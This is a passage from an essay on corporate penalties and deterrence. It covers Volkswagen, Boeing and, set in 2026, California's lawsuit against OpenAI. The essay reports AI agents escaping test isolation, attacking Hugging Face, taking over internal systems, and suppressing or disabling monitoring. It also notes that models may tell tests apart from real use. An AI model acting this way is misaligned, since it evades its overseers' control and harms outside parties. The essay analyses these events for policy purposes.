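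Based on these numbers, the companies can easily afford their fines, but the fines may still deter them. Whether they do depends on what each company gained from its violations and how likely it was to be caught. Much of Alphabet's total was for advertising practices that the Commission traced back more than ten years, so that part should be compared with the extra profit from those practices over the whole period.

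Proton also notes that the four companies' fines were 160 percent higher in 2025 than in 2022, but 7 percent lower than in 2024. Neither change is enough to tell whether the companies were obeying the law more, because total fines also depend on how many cases regulators finish in a year.

### Violations that nobody detects

Most of these studies can count only detected violations. Braithwaite, drawing on research by Eugene Soltes, cites financial companies that average more than two offences a week. Regulators hear about very few of these offences, so a company with a clean record may have followed the rules, escaped detection by luck or hidden its violations.

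Undetected violations can even reverse the apparent effect of enforcement. Suppose companies commit 100 violations a year and inspectors find 10 of them. If the government triples the detection rate and companies respond by cutting violations to 60, inspectors will find 18. Recorded violations will have risen by 80 percent, although actual violations fell by 40 percent. Larger fines can make enforcement look more effective than it is if they lead companies to hide violations instead of preventing them.

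Some researchers have reduced the problem. Shimshack and Ward used monthly reports that all the mills had to file. Johnson could observe compliance only at workplaces OSHA inspected, but he also found that injuries fell, which is harder to explain by a change in where inspectors went.

There are too few frontier developers for most of these statistical methods to work. California's incident reports will provide some data, but they depend on developers noticing incidents and admitting to them. A rise in reports could therefore mean that developers have become more careless or that they have become more honest.

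## Two case histories: Volkswagen and Boeing

Court records sometimes show what a company expected to pay, or what its managers knew while they were breaking the law, which regulators' statistics rarely do. Volkswagen and Boeing both deceived American regulators, and both could afford very large fines. Volkswagen bypassed an emissions test, and Boeing misled the aviation regulator about a new aircraft. Boeing employees were doing part of the regulator's work at the time, so its case also involves a company's influence over its own oversight.

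### What Volkswagen expected to pay

Starting with model year 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. According to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the cars on the road emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

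The law already allowed the EPA to seek up to $37,500 per car from Volkswagen, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars the agency first identified. But in a March 2016 statement, republished in Automotive World's *Volkswagen considers shareholder lawsuit to be without merit*, the company said it had expected fines in the tens or low hundreds of millions. The highest earlier American fine, in 2014, was $100 million for about 1.1 million vehicles, or $91 per car, about a 400th of the legal maximum. If cleaner equipment cost $200 a car, a $91 fine would not have made it worth installing even if detection had been certain.

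Volkswagen had a reason to say this, because shareholders were suing it for hiding the risk and its defence was that the risk had looked small. Some of its staff were more worried. ProPublica reported in 2018 that Oliver Schmidt, an engineer who had dealt with American regulators, showed executives a slide in July 2015 that included the word "Indictment?". But engineers had begun designing the engine in 2006, when the obvious precedent was even milder. In 1998, seven makers of truck engines had settled similar accusations for $83.4 million in civil penalties, or about $64 an engine, though they also had to spend much more on cleaner engines.

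### How outsiders found the deception

Regulators tested cars in a laboratory on a published driving cycle, which Volkswagen's software could recognise. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, paid researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions on the road instead, and the researchers published their results in March 2014. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen employees then spent more than 18 months giving regulators false explanations.

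The possibility of a fine had not made Volkswagen confess. In 2015 regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesels for sale, which put its whole American diesel business at risk. ProPublica reported that executives still sent Schmidt to mislead Californian officials. Another engineer, unwilling to keep lying, told the officials the truth that August, and Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating two weeks later. Market exclusion probably helped force the admission, but an employee also had to be willing to tell the truth.

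### What Volkswagen paid

Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three crimes and pay $4.3 billion, including a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. The Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* shows how prosecutors calculated that fine. They put the financial loss at about $17.1 billion and halved it because either side might have lost at trial. They then multiplied by two to four, depending on how blameworthy the company was, for a range of $17.1 billion to $34.2 billion. They took about 20 percent off the bottom of the range for cooperation, then subtracted $11 billion that Volkswagen had already promised to car owners and an environmental fund.

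Volkswagen employees' destruction of documents raised the bottom of the company's fine range under the sentencing guidelines by about $3.4 billion. The law therefore punished the cover-up as well as the original offence, although a company that doubts it will be caught may not care.

In total, Volkswagen paid more than $25 billion in the United States, or about $43,000 for each of 580,000 cars. Much of this went to buying back cars and compensating owners. Volkswagen estimates the worldwide cost at about €33 billion, according to cash.ch's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef*.

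Europe was much more lenient, although Volkswagen had sold about 8 million of the cars there. As of early 2018, ProPublica had found no major European fine. Later that year German prosecutors collected €1 billion, but only €5 million of it was a fine, the legal maximum, and the rest was disgorgement. The order covered 10.7 million cars worldwide, or about €93 per car.

### Who went to prison

American courts sentenced Schmidt to seven years and another engineer, James Liang, to 40 months. Schmidt's judge said he wanted to deter other corporate officials from following illegal orders. But Schmidt was not the mastermind, and the FBI could arrest him only because he had visited Florida. Germany does not normally extradite its citizens to countries outside the European Union, so most of the other people charged could avoid an American prison by staying in Germany.

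German courts took much longer. In May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former managers of fraud. It sentenced Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, to four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, another senior engineer, to two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). The other two received suspended sentences. One of them, the highest-ranking defendant, got the shortest sentence of the four, according to Connor's *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (2025). The convictions are under appeal. cash.ch's *VW-Dieselaffäre* reports that the last large trial has only just begun, with hearings scheduled until December 2028.

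Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's Audi brand, received a 21-month suspended sentence and had to pay €1.1 million. His conviction became final in December 2025. Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive during most of the fraud, denies responsibility. A court has halted his case because he is too ill to stand trial. In 2021 he agreed to pay the company €11.2 million, less than he earned in 2014, and shareholders are challenging that settlement.

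A manager deciding in 2006 whether to approve the software could reasonably have expected any punishment to be distant and uncertain. Prosecutors eventually had strong evidence, but the main German prison sentences still came almost 20 years after the project began.

### Whether other manufacturers stopped

Not all of them did. In January 2024, the American engine maker Cummins agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.675 billion, the largest ever under the Clean Air Act. The government alleged that Cummins had put defeat devices, meaning equipment or software that disables emission controls, in 630,000 engines for Ram pickup trucks from model years 2013 to 2019. If that is true, Cummins kept installing them for several years after Volkswagen was caught. Cummins admitted no wrongdoing. It had also been one of the seven companies in the 1998 settlement. Hino, a truck maker owned by Toyota, pleaded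 guilty in 2025 to a scheme that included submitting false emissions data between 2010 and 2019.

These cases are evidence against general deterrence, but they involve designs already in production in 2015. A company that has been cheating for years cannot stop without expensive changes, and a sudden redesign may attract attention. Volkswagen's punishment could therefore have discouraged new schemes while giving companies with old ones more reason to hide them.

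Measurements on European roads suggest that better detection mattered more than the scandal. In road tests compiled in 2017, recent diesel models emitted on average roughly four times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. ProPublica called cheating endemic, though manufacturers denied wrongdoing and some had exploited loopholes in the rules. From September 2017, the EU required new models to pass a test on real roads. Later measurements of passing traffic found much lower emissions from diesels approved under that test than from diesels approved under the old one, including many sold after 2015. Not all of the reduction can be credited to detection, because technology also improved and the new test was a stricter legal standard.

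### How far American enforcement has weakened

In January 2026, the US Justice Department told prosecutors to stop bringing criminal charges against people who sell or install defeat devices for vehicles already on the road. The order relied on a new legal theory that the Clean Air Act makes this conduct only a civil offence. It could affect more than a dozen pending cases and more than 20 investigations, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*.

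President Trump pardoned nine people in July, including Aaron Rudolf, whom officials had linked to more than 250,000 defeat devices. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) lists $10 million in civil and criminal penalties against Rudolf and his company, which was at most $40 per device even before the pardon.

Civil penalties remain available. National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026) counts 172 civil defeat-device cases and 17 criminal ones in fiscal years 2020 to 2023. The civil cases brought in about 91 percent of the penalties, so curbing criminal prosecutions mainly removes the threat of prison, which a business owner cannot treat as an expense. Jacobs (2026), in *Feds Won’t Pursue Criminal Charges Against Tuners for OBDII Tampering Anymore*, points out that Cummins's penalty was civil, so the government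 could still impose one like it. Prosecutors could probably still bring fraud and obstruction charges against a manufacturer that copied Volkswagen.

Private lawsuits may not fill the gap. In September 2026, a federal judge in Michigan ended a class action over the marketing of Ram diesels with Cummins engines, holding that the Clean Air Act overrode the claims (Law360's *FCA, Cummins Win Ram Diesel Suit Over EPA Preemption*).

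The EPA has also proposed weakening a physical safeguard. Many diesel engines lose power if the driver lets the exhaust-cleaning fluid run out, and in July 2026 the agency proposed ending that loss of power. Environmental groups object in NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) that this would encourage tampering. The emission limits would stay the same. A public health official quoted in Reichley's *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (2026) made a similar point about prosecutions, that a softer policy leaves the rules intact and can be reversed by the next president.

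### Boeing and its regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new airliner is safe, but American law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer. Members of a special unit at Boeing, paid by the company, check designs and test results and sign approvals for the FAA. The FAA supervises the unit and decides which tasks to keep. A congressional investigation in 2020 counted about 1,500 Boeing employees in this role and about 45 FAA staff overseeing them. It also cited an internal survey in which 39 percent of the unit members who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

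The FAA has good reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft best, and the FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Delegation was also lawful and the government chose it, so it does not by itself prove regulatory capture.

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had an automated system called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in a simulator, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if such training became necessary. Two Boeing pilots learned in 2016 that MCAS could operate at lower speeds than they had told the FAA, but did not tell the agency. The FAA officials who set training requirements then left MCAS out of their report, and pilots' manuals did not explain it. Crashes in Indonesia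 in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 killed 346 people.

The FAA had kept the decision about training for itself, so the deception was a bypass through misreporting. Delegation failed elsewhere in the process. According to the congressional investigation, several members of Boeing's unit knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react to MCAS in a simulator, with results he considered catastrophic, but none told the FAA.

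### The deferred prosecution agreement

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government and immediately postponed the case under a deferred prosecution agreement. In such an agreement, a company admits the facts, pays an agreed sum and promises to reform. Prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps its promises for a set period, usually about three years. If it breaks them, prosecutors can take the company to court and use its admissions as evidence. This should be a strong specific deterrent, because the company knows exactly what it has to do and what charge it faces if it fails.

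Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and a fine of $243.6 million. Prosecutors based the fine on what Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. Because Boeing could hope to escape detection, a fine equal to its gain was by itself far too small to deter the deception. Boeing lost roughly $20 billion when regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months, but that loss followed from the crashes, without which the deception might never have come to light.

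The agreement did not require an outside monitor, so Boeing reported on its own progress. In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Paul Cassell, the victims' lawyer, says in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the accident exposed Boeing's failure to meet its obligations. The Justice Department concluded in May 2024 that Boeing had breached the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty.

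Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that plea deal. In 2025, under a new administration, prosecutors offered Boeing a deal without a guilty plea. It required Boeing to pay another $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million to the families, and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He thought the deal did not hold Boeing sufficiently accountable, but said he had no power to block it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

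Boeing's fine for the breach was thus the same size as its original fine, and the company still avoided a conviction. Prosecutors argued that a jury might have acquitted it, according to WTOP's *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). That risk was real, but Boeing's earlier admissions should have reduced it. Other companies may conclude that they can survive breaking such an agreement.

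Nobody at Boeing went to prison. Prosecutors charged only one person, the technical pilot Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job in 2019 but left with about $62 million in benefits. He later paid $1 million to settle charges that he had misled investors. In August 2026, a Delaware court dismissed a suit that sought to hold directors and officers responsible for the safety problems that led to the 2024 accident (Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

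The penalty that most directly addressed capture was far smaller than either of Boeing's criminal fines. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, less than half an hour of its revenue, partly for interfering with the independence of safety officials. It alleged that a Boeing employee pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve an aircraft the member believed did not comply with the rules, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. The same month, the FAA said it would again let Boeing issue some of the final safety certificates for its aircraft.

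### Punishing a company the country needs

The United States punished Volkswagen much more harshly than Germany did. It was far more lenient with Boeing, which is one of the world's two main makers of large airliners and a major defence contractor. A conviction could have complicated Boeing's government contracts. The difference in treatment looks like favouritism towards national champions, and ProPublica reported that European regulators had been reluctant to handicap their own carmakers.

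However, two cases cannot prove it. Cummins is American and still paid a record penalty. The evidence was also stronger against Volkswagen than against Boeing. Volkswagen's engineers had built the deception into the cars, and a prosecutor told the court that the scheme "went to the top of the organization" (Fortune (2017)). The charge against Boeing rested mainly on what two pilots had told the FAA. German law was another obstacle because it does not hold companies criminally liable.

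### Where the comparison with AI fails

Inspectors can measure car exhaust against a legal limit, as they can with the factory emissions in Gujarat. The West Virginia researchers tested Volkswagen's cars with a portable instrument and didn't need the company's permission. No comparable instrument can establish whether an AI model would deceive its operators or help a determined person make a weapon. A test that finds nothing may have been too weak, and outsiders cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally.

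Intent would also be harder to prove. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently under test because engineers had programmed them to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and a model might behave better in a test even if nobody designed it to. A prosecutor who found a gap like Volkswagen's between test results and real-world behavior would still have to show that the developer knew about it and misreported it.

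Some breaches of AI safety rules are easier to prove, such as skipping a promised test or publishing a result that contradicts the company's own records. Boeing is the better comparison for these, because the FAA needed information that Boeing's employees already had. Emails, test logs and witnesses can prove that kind of concealment without new measurement science, if someone obtains the evidence before an accident.

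## The first enforcement against AI companies

The first public accusation under California's SB 53 relied on what OpenAI had published about itself. In early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex and rated its cybersecurity risk as "high". The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's safety framework required extra safeguards for a model with that rating and that the company had released it without them.

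Fortune (2026) described the case as a possible first test of the law and quoted OpenAI as saying it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI argued that the extra safeguards applied only to models with a degree of autonomy that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown in testing. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode objected that OpenAI had neither admitted departing from its plan nor changed the plan before the release.

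SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. A court could apply the contract-law rule that unclear wording is read against its author, which would give developers a reason to write clearly. Or it could decide that the state may not penalize a company without fair warning of what the rule required, which would reward vague frameworks. The law's good-faith exception would not settle the question, because it protects statements and the alleged breach was a failure to act.

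California has announced no penalty or lawsuit over the complaint. One broken promise would have cost OpenAI at most $1 million, so the state had little to gain from a long dispute over the meaning of a few words. Nobody outside the company knows whether the complaint contributed to OpenAI's decision in May to put its SB 53 commitments into a separate, weaker document.

### The Hugging Face incident

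California alleges that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and that it lasted roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face.

Developers often remove a model's ordinary safeguards during testing because they cannot measure what it can do if it refuses to try. That leaves isolation and monitoring as the main safety controls. Both failed here, and OpenAI later admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The agents bypassed the isolation, but whether OpenAI also bypassed a control depends on what monitoring it had promised and whether it described that monitoring truthfully.

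The state said that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to Mission Local. Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also qualify, but only if its behaviour shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Hundreds of agents attacking another company arguably showed such an increase, but the state evidently did not read the law that way.

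The hack was close to the kind of near miss that Weil would make very expensive for developers. SB 53, passed partly to give the public early warning of catastrophic risks, did not require OpenAI to report the hack.

### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. He revealed the subpoena on October 1. On November 16 he sued OpenAI Group, the business, and OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it, in San Francisco Superior Court.

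The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about it. The state alleges that OpenAI promised secure test environments and close monitoring, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. It cites other incidents, including access to foreign government databases of health information and an attack in which agents gained administrator-level control of OpenAI's own critical systems.

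OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher figure than any it had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 cyberattacks on outsiders.

Bonta brought two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A business can break this law by making statements that are likely to deceive the public, even unintentionally. The second is public nuisance, which covers conditions that endanger a whole community, such as a polluted river or a blocked road. California argues that unsafe testing is such a condition because the possible harm to everyone with an internet-connected computer outweighs the social value of testing that way.

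### Why the state used older laws

Bonta brought the state's biggest AI safety case under the unfair competition and nuisance statutes, the only ones cited on the complaint's title page. Neither claim arises under SB 53, which contains the penalties California wrote for AI safety, or under the 2025 agreement in which Bonta accepted OpenAI's restructuring. SB 53 could still matter, because a breach of almost any other law can serve as the "unlawful" practice in an unfair competition case.

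SB 53 was a poor fit for what had happened. It mainly requires developers to publish policies and report on risks. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts this with the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required them to take steps against misuse of their models. Careless testing does not in itself violate SB 53. The law also provides only monetary penalties, while Bonta wanted a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests its models.

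The restructuring agreement has the opposite problem. A judge could order OpenAI to obey it, but it sets no penalty. When he signed it, Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). The lawsuit may help him do so. The state will want internal emails and minutes to prove that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety, and those documents could also show whether the directors had considered only the mission, as the agreement requires.

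Under the older law, the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, a 400th of SB 53's cap, but the total depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, each defendant would owe $200,000. If a million Californians saw a misleading assurance and each viewer counted as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant.

Courts have accepted very large counts of violations before. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The state could count the brochures that company had handed out. Far fewer people read a developer's statements about its test environments, so California may struggle to reach a similar number. The judge also has to consider the defendant's assets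 and net worth when setting the penalty, which SB 53's flat cap leaves little room to do.

California also wants disgorgement, which could matter more than the penalties but would be hard to calculate. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was not yet on sale, so it had earned nothing directly. The state could try to estimate what OpenAI saved by not paying for better monitoring, or what it gained by finishing its tests sooner. Either figure would be rough, and OpenAI's experts would dispute it for months.

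The most useful remedy may be the court order. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the order would force OpenAI to use secure test environments and monitoring systems. Once a judge has ordered specific safeguards, the state no longer has to prove that skipping them was unfair or deceptive. The set penalty for intentionally violating such an order is only $6,000 a day, or about $2.2 million a year, but a judge can also hold a company in contempt, which few executives would want to risk.

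### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions.

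NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their systems, too, hacked into places they should not have. This might help OpenAI argue that nobody yet knew how to contain such agents, but it doesn't excuse the company if its own precautions were inadequate. California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in an environment with known kinds of weakness. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it harder for the company to claim it was surprised.

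The two sides also disagree about the investigation. The state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that OpenAI said it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The state responded by pointing to an agent's June hack of an Australian government health statistics site.

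No court has ruled on any of this. The nuisance claim is probably the more uncertain of the two, because judges disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond land and physical hazards. California has had one notable success with such a claim, against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes. Santa Clara County filed that case in 2000, and the companies settled it for $305 million in 2019. If the case against OpenAI took as long, the models at issue would be obsolete before anyone paid.

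But a lawsuit can affect a company long before it ends. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial might produce a fuller account of what happened. That would help other regulators and possibly other victims, but a settlement could keep the documents private.

### Other cases in the United States

The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that a group of 15 states is seeking answers about the breach. The states have told OpenAI to preserve its records. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation of the whole industry. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users, and Florida has sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Unlike those lawsuits, which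 concern a finished product and its customers, California's case concerns tests inside a laboratory and damage to people who never used the model.

In a suit dated November 12, four nonprofits use the same law to accuse Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, of unfair competition. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks only a court order, because private parties cannot collect civil penalties under this law. Unlike the Attorney General, they must also show that the unfair practice cost them money or property, and this requirement may well end the case early.

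The nonprofits quote Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warns investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If that is right, even an insured developer could not pay the damages in the worst cases, which matters for deterrence even if the nonprofits lose. They want a judge to make five companies change their practices before any such disaster, but judges are usually reluctant to run an industry.

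### The European AI Office

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, could not use its enforcement powers until August 2, 2026. Its mildest formal tool is a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

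California's Attorney General can subpoena a company, but if it answers inadequately, he has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. In Europe, an inadequate answer is itself a breach that can bring a fine based on the company's turnover. A developer accused of sending blog posts and redacted messages would therefore risk a much larger penalty in Europe than in California.

Most large developers have tried to lower their risk by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among those that signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Signing does not protect a company from fines, but the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. The Commission has also warned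 companies that don't sign to expect more requests for information, so Meta may face more scrutiny even if it is never fined.

The Hugging Face incident might not be an easy case under European law either. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI could argue that this exemption covers its experiments. The Commission could reply that one of the models was already public, and that the act requires developers to reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. No court has yet decided which reading is right.

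The Commission has announced no fine under these powers. That is unsurprising after four months, since it must send a developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing one. It took 13 months to investigate Apple and Meta under the Digital Markets Act before fining them in April 2025, and its officials had much more experience with app stores than they have with frontier models.

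### What changed after each threat

No government has publicly imposed a final penalty on a frontier developer for breaking an AI safety law, so any evidence of deterrence so far concerns only the threat of penalties. The best way to look for it is to compare what OpenAI did with what it had reason to fear at the time.

SB 53 had been in force for six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. It had not led OpenAI to monitor its tests properly, but this is weak evidence against penalties in general, because the law barely covered internal testing and its cap on penalties was tiny. In June, OpenAI's expected penalty for poor monitoring would have been close to zero.

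OpenAI announced its main changes in August, including more isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents and faster intervention when they misbehave. Bonta opened his formal investigation later, so the subpoena cannot have caused these changes. The prospect of legal trouble may still have contributed, since lawsuits were foreseeable and European fines became possible 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Bonta also said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start" (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

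But OpenAI also had strong reasons to act even without the threat of a fine. It called the attack a "warning shot", and its agents had at some point taken over critical systems inside the company. Publicity added pressure, because customers who let OpenAI's agents work on their computers could read about the attack in the newspapers. The law, the publicity and the company's own alarm all came within a few weeks, so nobody can say how much of the August programme each one caused. The speed of the response suggests that alarm and publicity caused most of it.

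The subpoena led OpenAI to give the Attorney General a count of more than 80 losses of control, which was more than it had published or outside researchers had found. It probably would not have volunteered that figure. In October, the company reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Legal pressure may have encouraged that disclosure too, although OpenAI had already begun publishing incidents voluntarily and outsiders were finding others on their own.

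Three weeks is too short to judge the lawsuit's effect. OpenAI announced its agreements with four embedded assessors in mid-November, at about the time Bonta sued, but such contracts take months to negotiate. If the suit has an effect, it should appear after press coverage has declined, in decisions that require OpenAI to give something up, such as delaying a test because the monitoring is not ready.

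Rival developers Anthropic and Meta also searched for incidents and disclosed some, though California had sued neither. That again suggests that the attack itself changed behaviour more than any legal threat did. This evidence is limited because Bonta had said in September that he was examining Anthropic as well, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Major developers later signed an agreement on responsible development organised by the White House, but it is not binding, so it adds no penalty.

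The lawsuit could also discourage developers from monitoring their agents. California drew much of its case from OpenAI's own disclosures, including the October report on monitoring and the count of 80 incidents. If the state sues a developer that found 80 incidents through close monitoring, but not a careless rival that found five because it monitored very little, the easiest way to avoid a lawsuit is to stop looking for incidents. Bonta's allegation of stonewalling creates an opposing incentive by signaling that hiding incidents also brings trouble. That incentive works only if the state can discover incidents that the company never wrote down.

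## Companies and states beyond the reach of a fine

California can enforce its laws against OpenAI because the company has its headquarters, staff and customers there. A company based elsewhere may be able to refuse to pay a fine, keep its product out of the country threatening the fine, or ask its own government to retaliate. It may be impossible to enforce a fine against foreign governments or the developers they protect, whatever they do.

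### Refusing to pay from abroad

The American message board 4chan has no staff or property in Britain, so it has ignored fines from Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it £450,000 for having no age checks and £70,000 for two other breaches, with further penalties of £800 a day if it did not comply by April (Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*). 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with a cartoon of a giant hamster (City AM's *4Chan ridicules Ofcom after UK regulator issues £500K fine*).

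In October, Ofcom's chief executive told a parliamentary committee that companies had paid only two of eleven fines. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a news report that four of the offending sites had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing. Ofcom had already reported 16 fines in March, so the two totals were probably counted differently.

Courts in one country seldom collect another country's fines. American and English judges will often enforce a foreign award of damages, which settles a dispute between private parties. But a government imposes a fine under its power to punish, and by long tradition that power ends at the border. Without this rule, a court would have to collect fines for every foreign government or decide which ones deserved its help.

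The American court that dismissed 4chan's lawsuit against Ofcom in 2026 mentioned this rule and noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, treats these remarks as settling the matter. The remarks were not necessary to the decision and do not bind other judges, but they make it unlikely that Ofcom will try to collect.

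A British fine for failing to test an AI model for biological weapons risks would probably raise fewer constitutional problems in the United States than a fine for failing to restrict what users post. An American court could still refuse to enforce it because it is a foreign penalty. Victims who won damages in Britain would have a better chance of collecting them in the United States than the British government would have of collecting its fine.

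Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial-recognition database from billions of online photographs, has resisted much larger fines. Between 2022 and 2024, data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million in total. Clearview replied that it had no offices or customers in the EU and that European law did not apply to it. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb said the authorities had found no way to enforce the fines, and filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which could put Clearview's executives at risk if they travelled to Europe. American law had more effect on the company. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States.

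Most companies do not behave like 4chan. Byrne writes that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, refused. Nearly 80 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in Britain now have age checks, and Ofcom (2026) reports that one provider introduced them as the regulator fined it £730,000. Frontier developers are more like these companies than like 4chan, because they have large customers in Britain and several have offices there.

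Two bills before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign regulators in American courts over such orders. A regulator might then have to pay damages over a fine it had been unable to collect.

### Leaving or withholding a product

Apple announced in June 2026 that it would keep its new Siri AI features off iPhones and iPads in the EU but still offer them on Macs. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Apple to give rival assistants similar access to its devices. Apple argued that this access would let hijacked AI systems read messages and make purchases (PhoneArena's *Apple says Siri AI will be delayed in the European Union*, 2026). It asked for 18 months to build a safer arrangement. The Commission refused to exempt it for that long and said the decision to withhold the features was "Apple's and Apple's only" (PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your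 iPhone is Apple's fault*).

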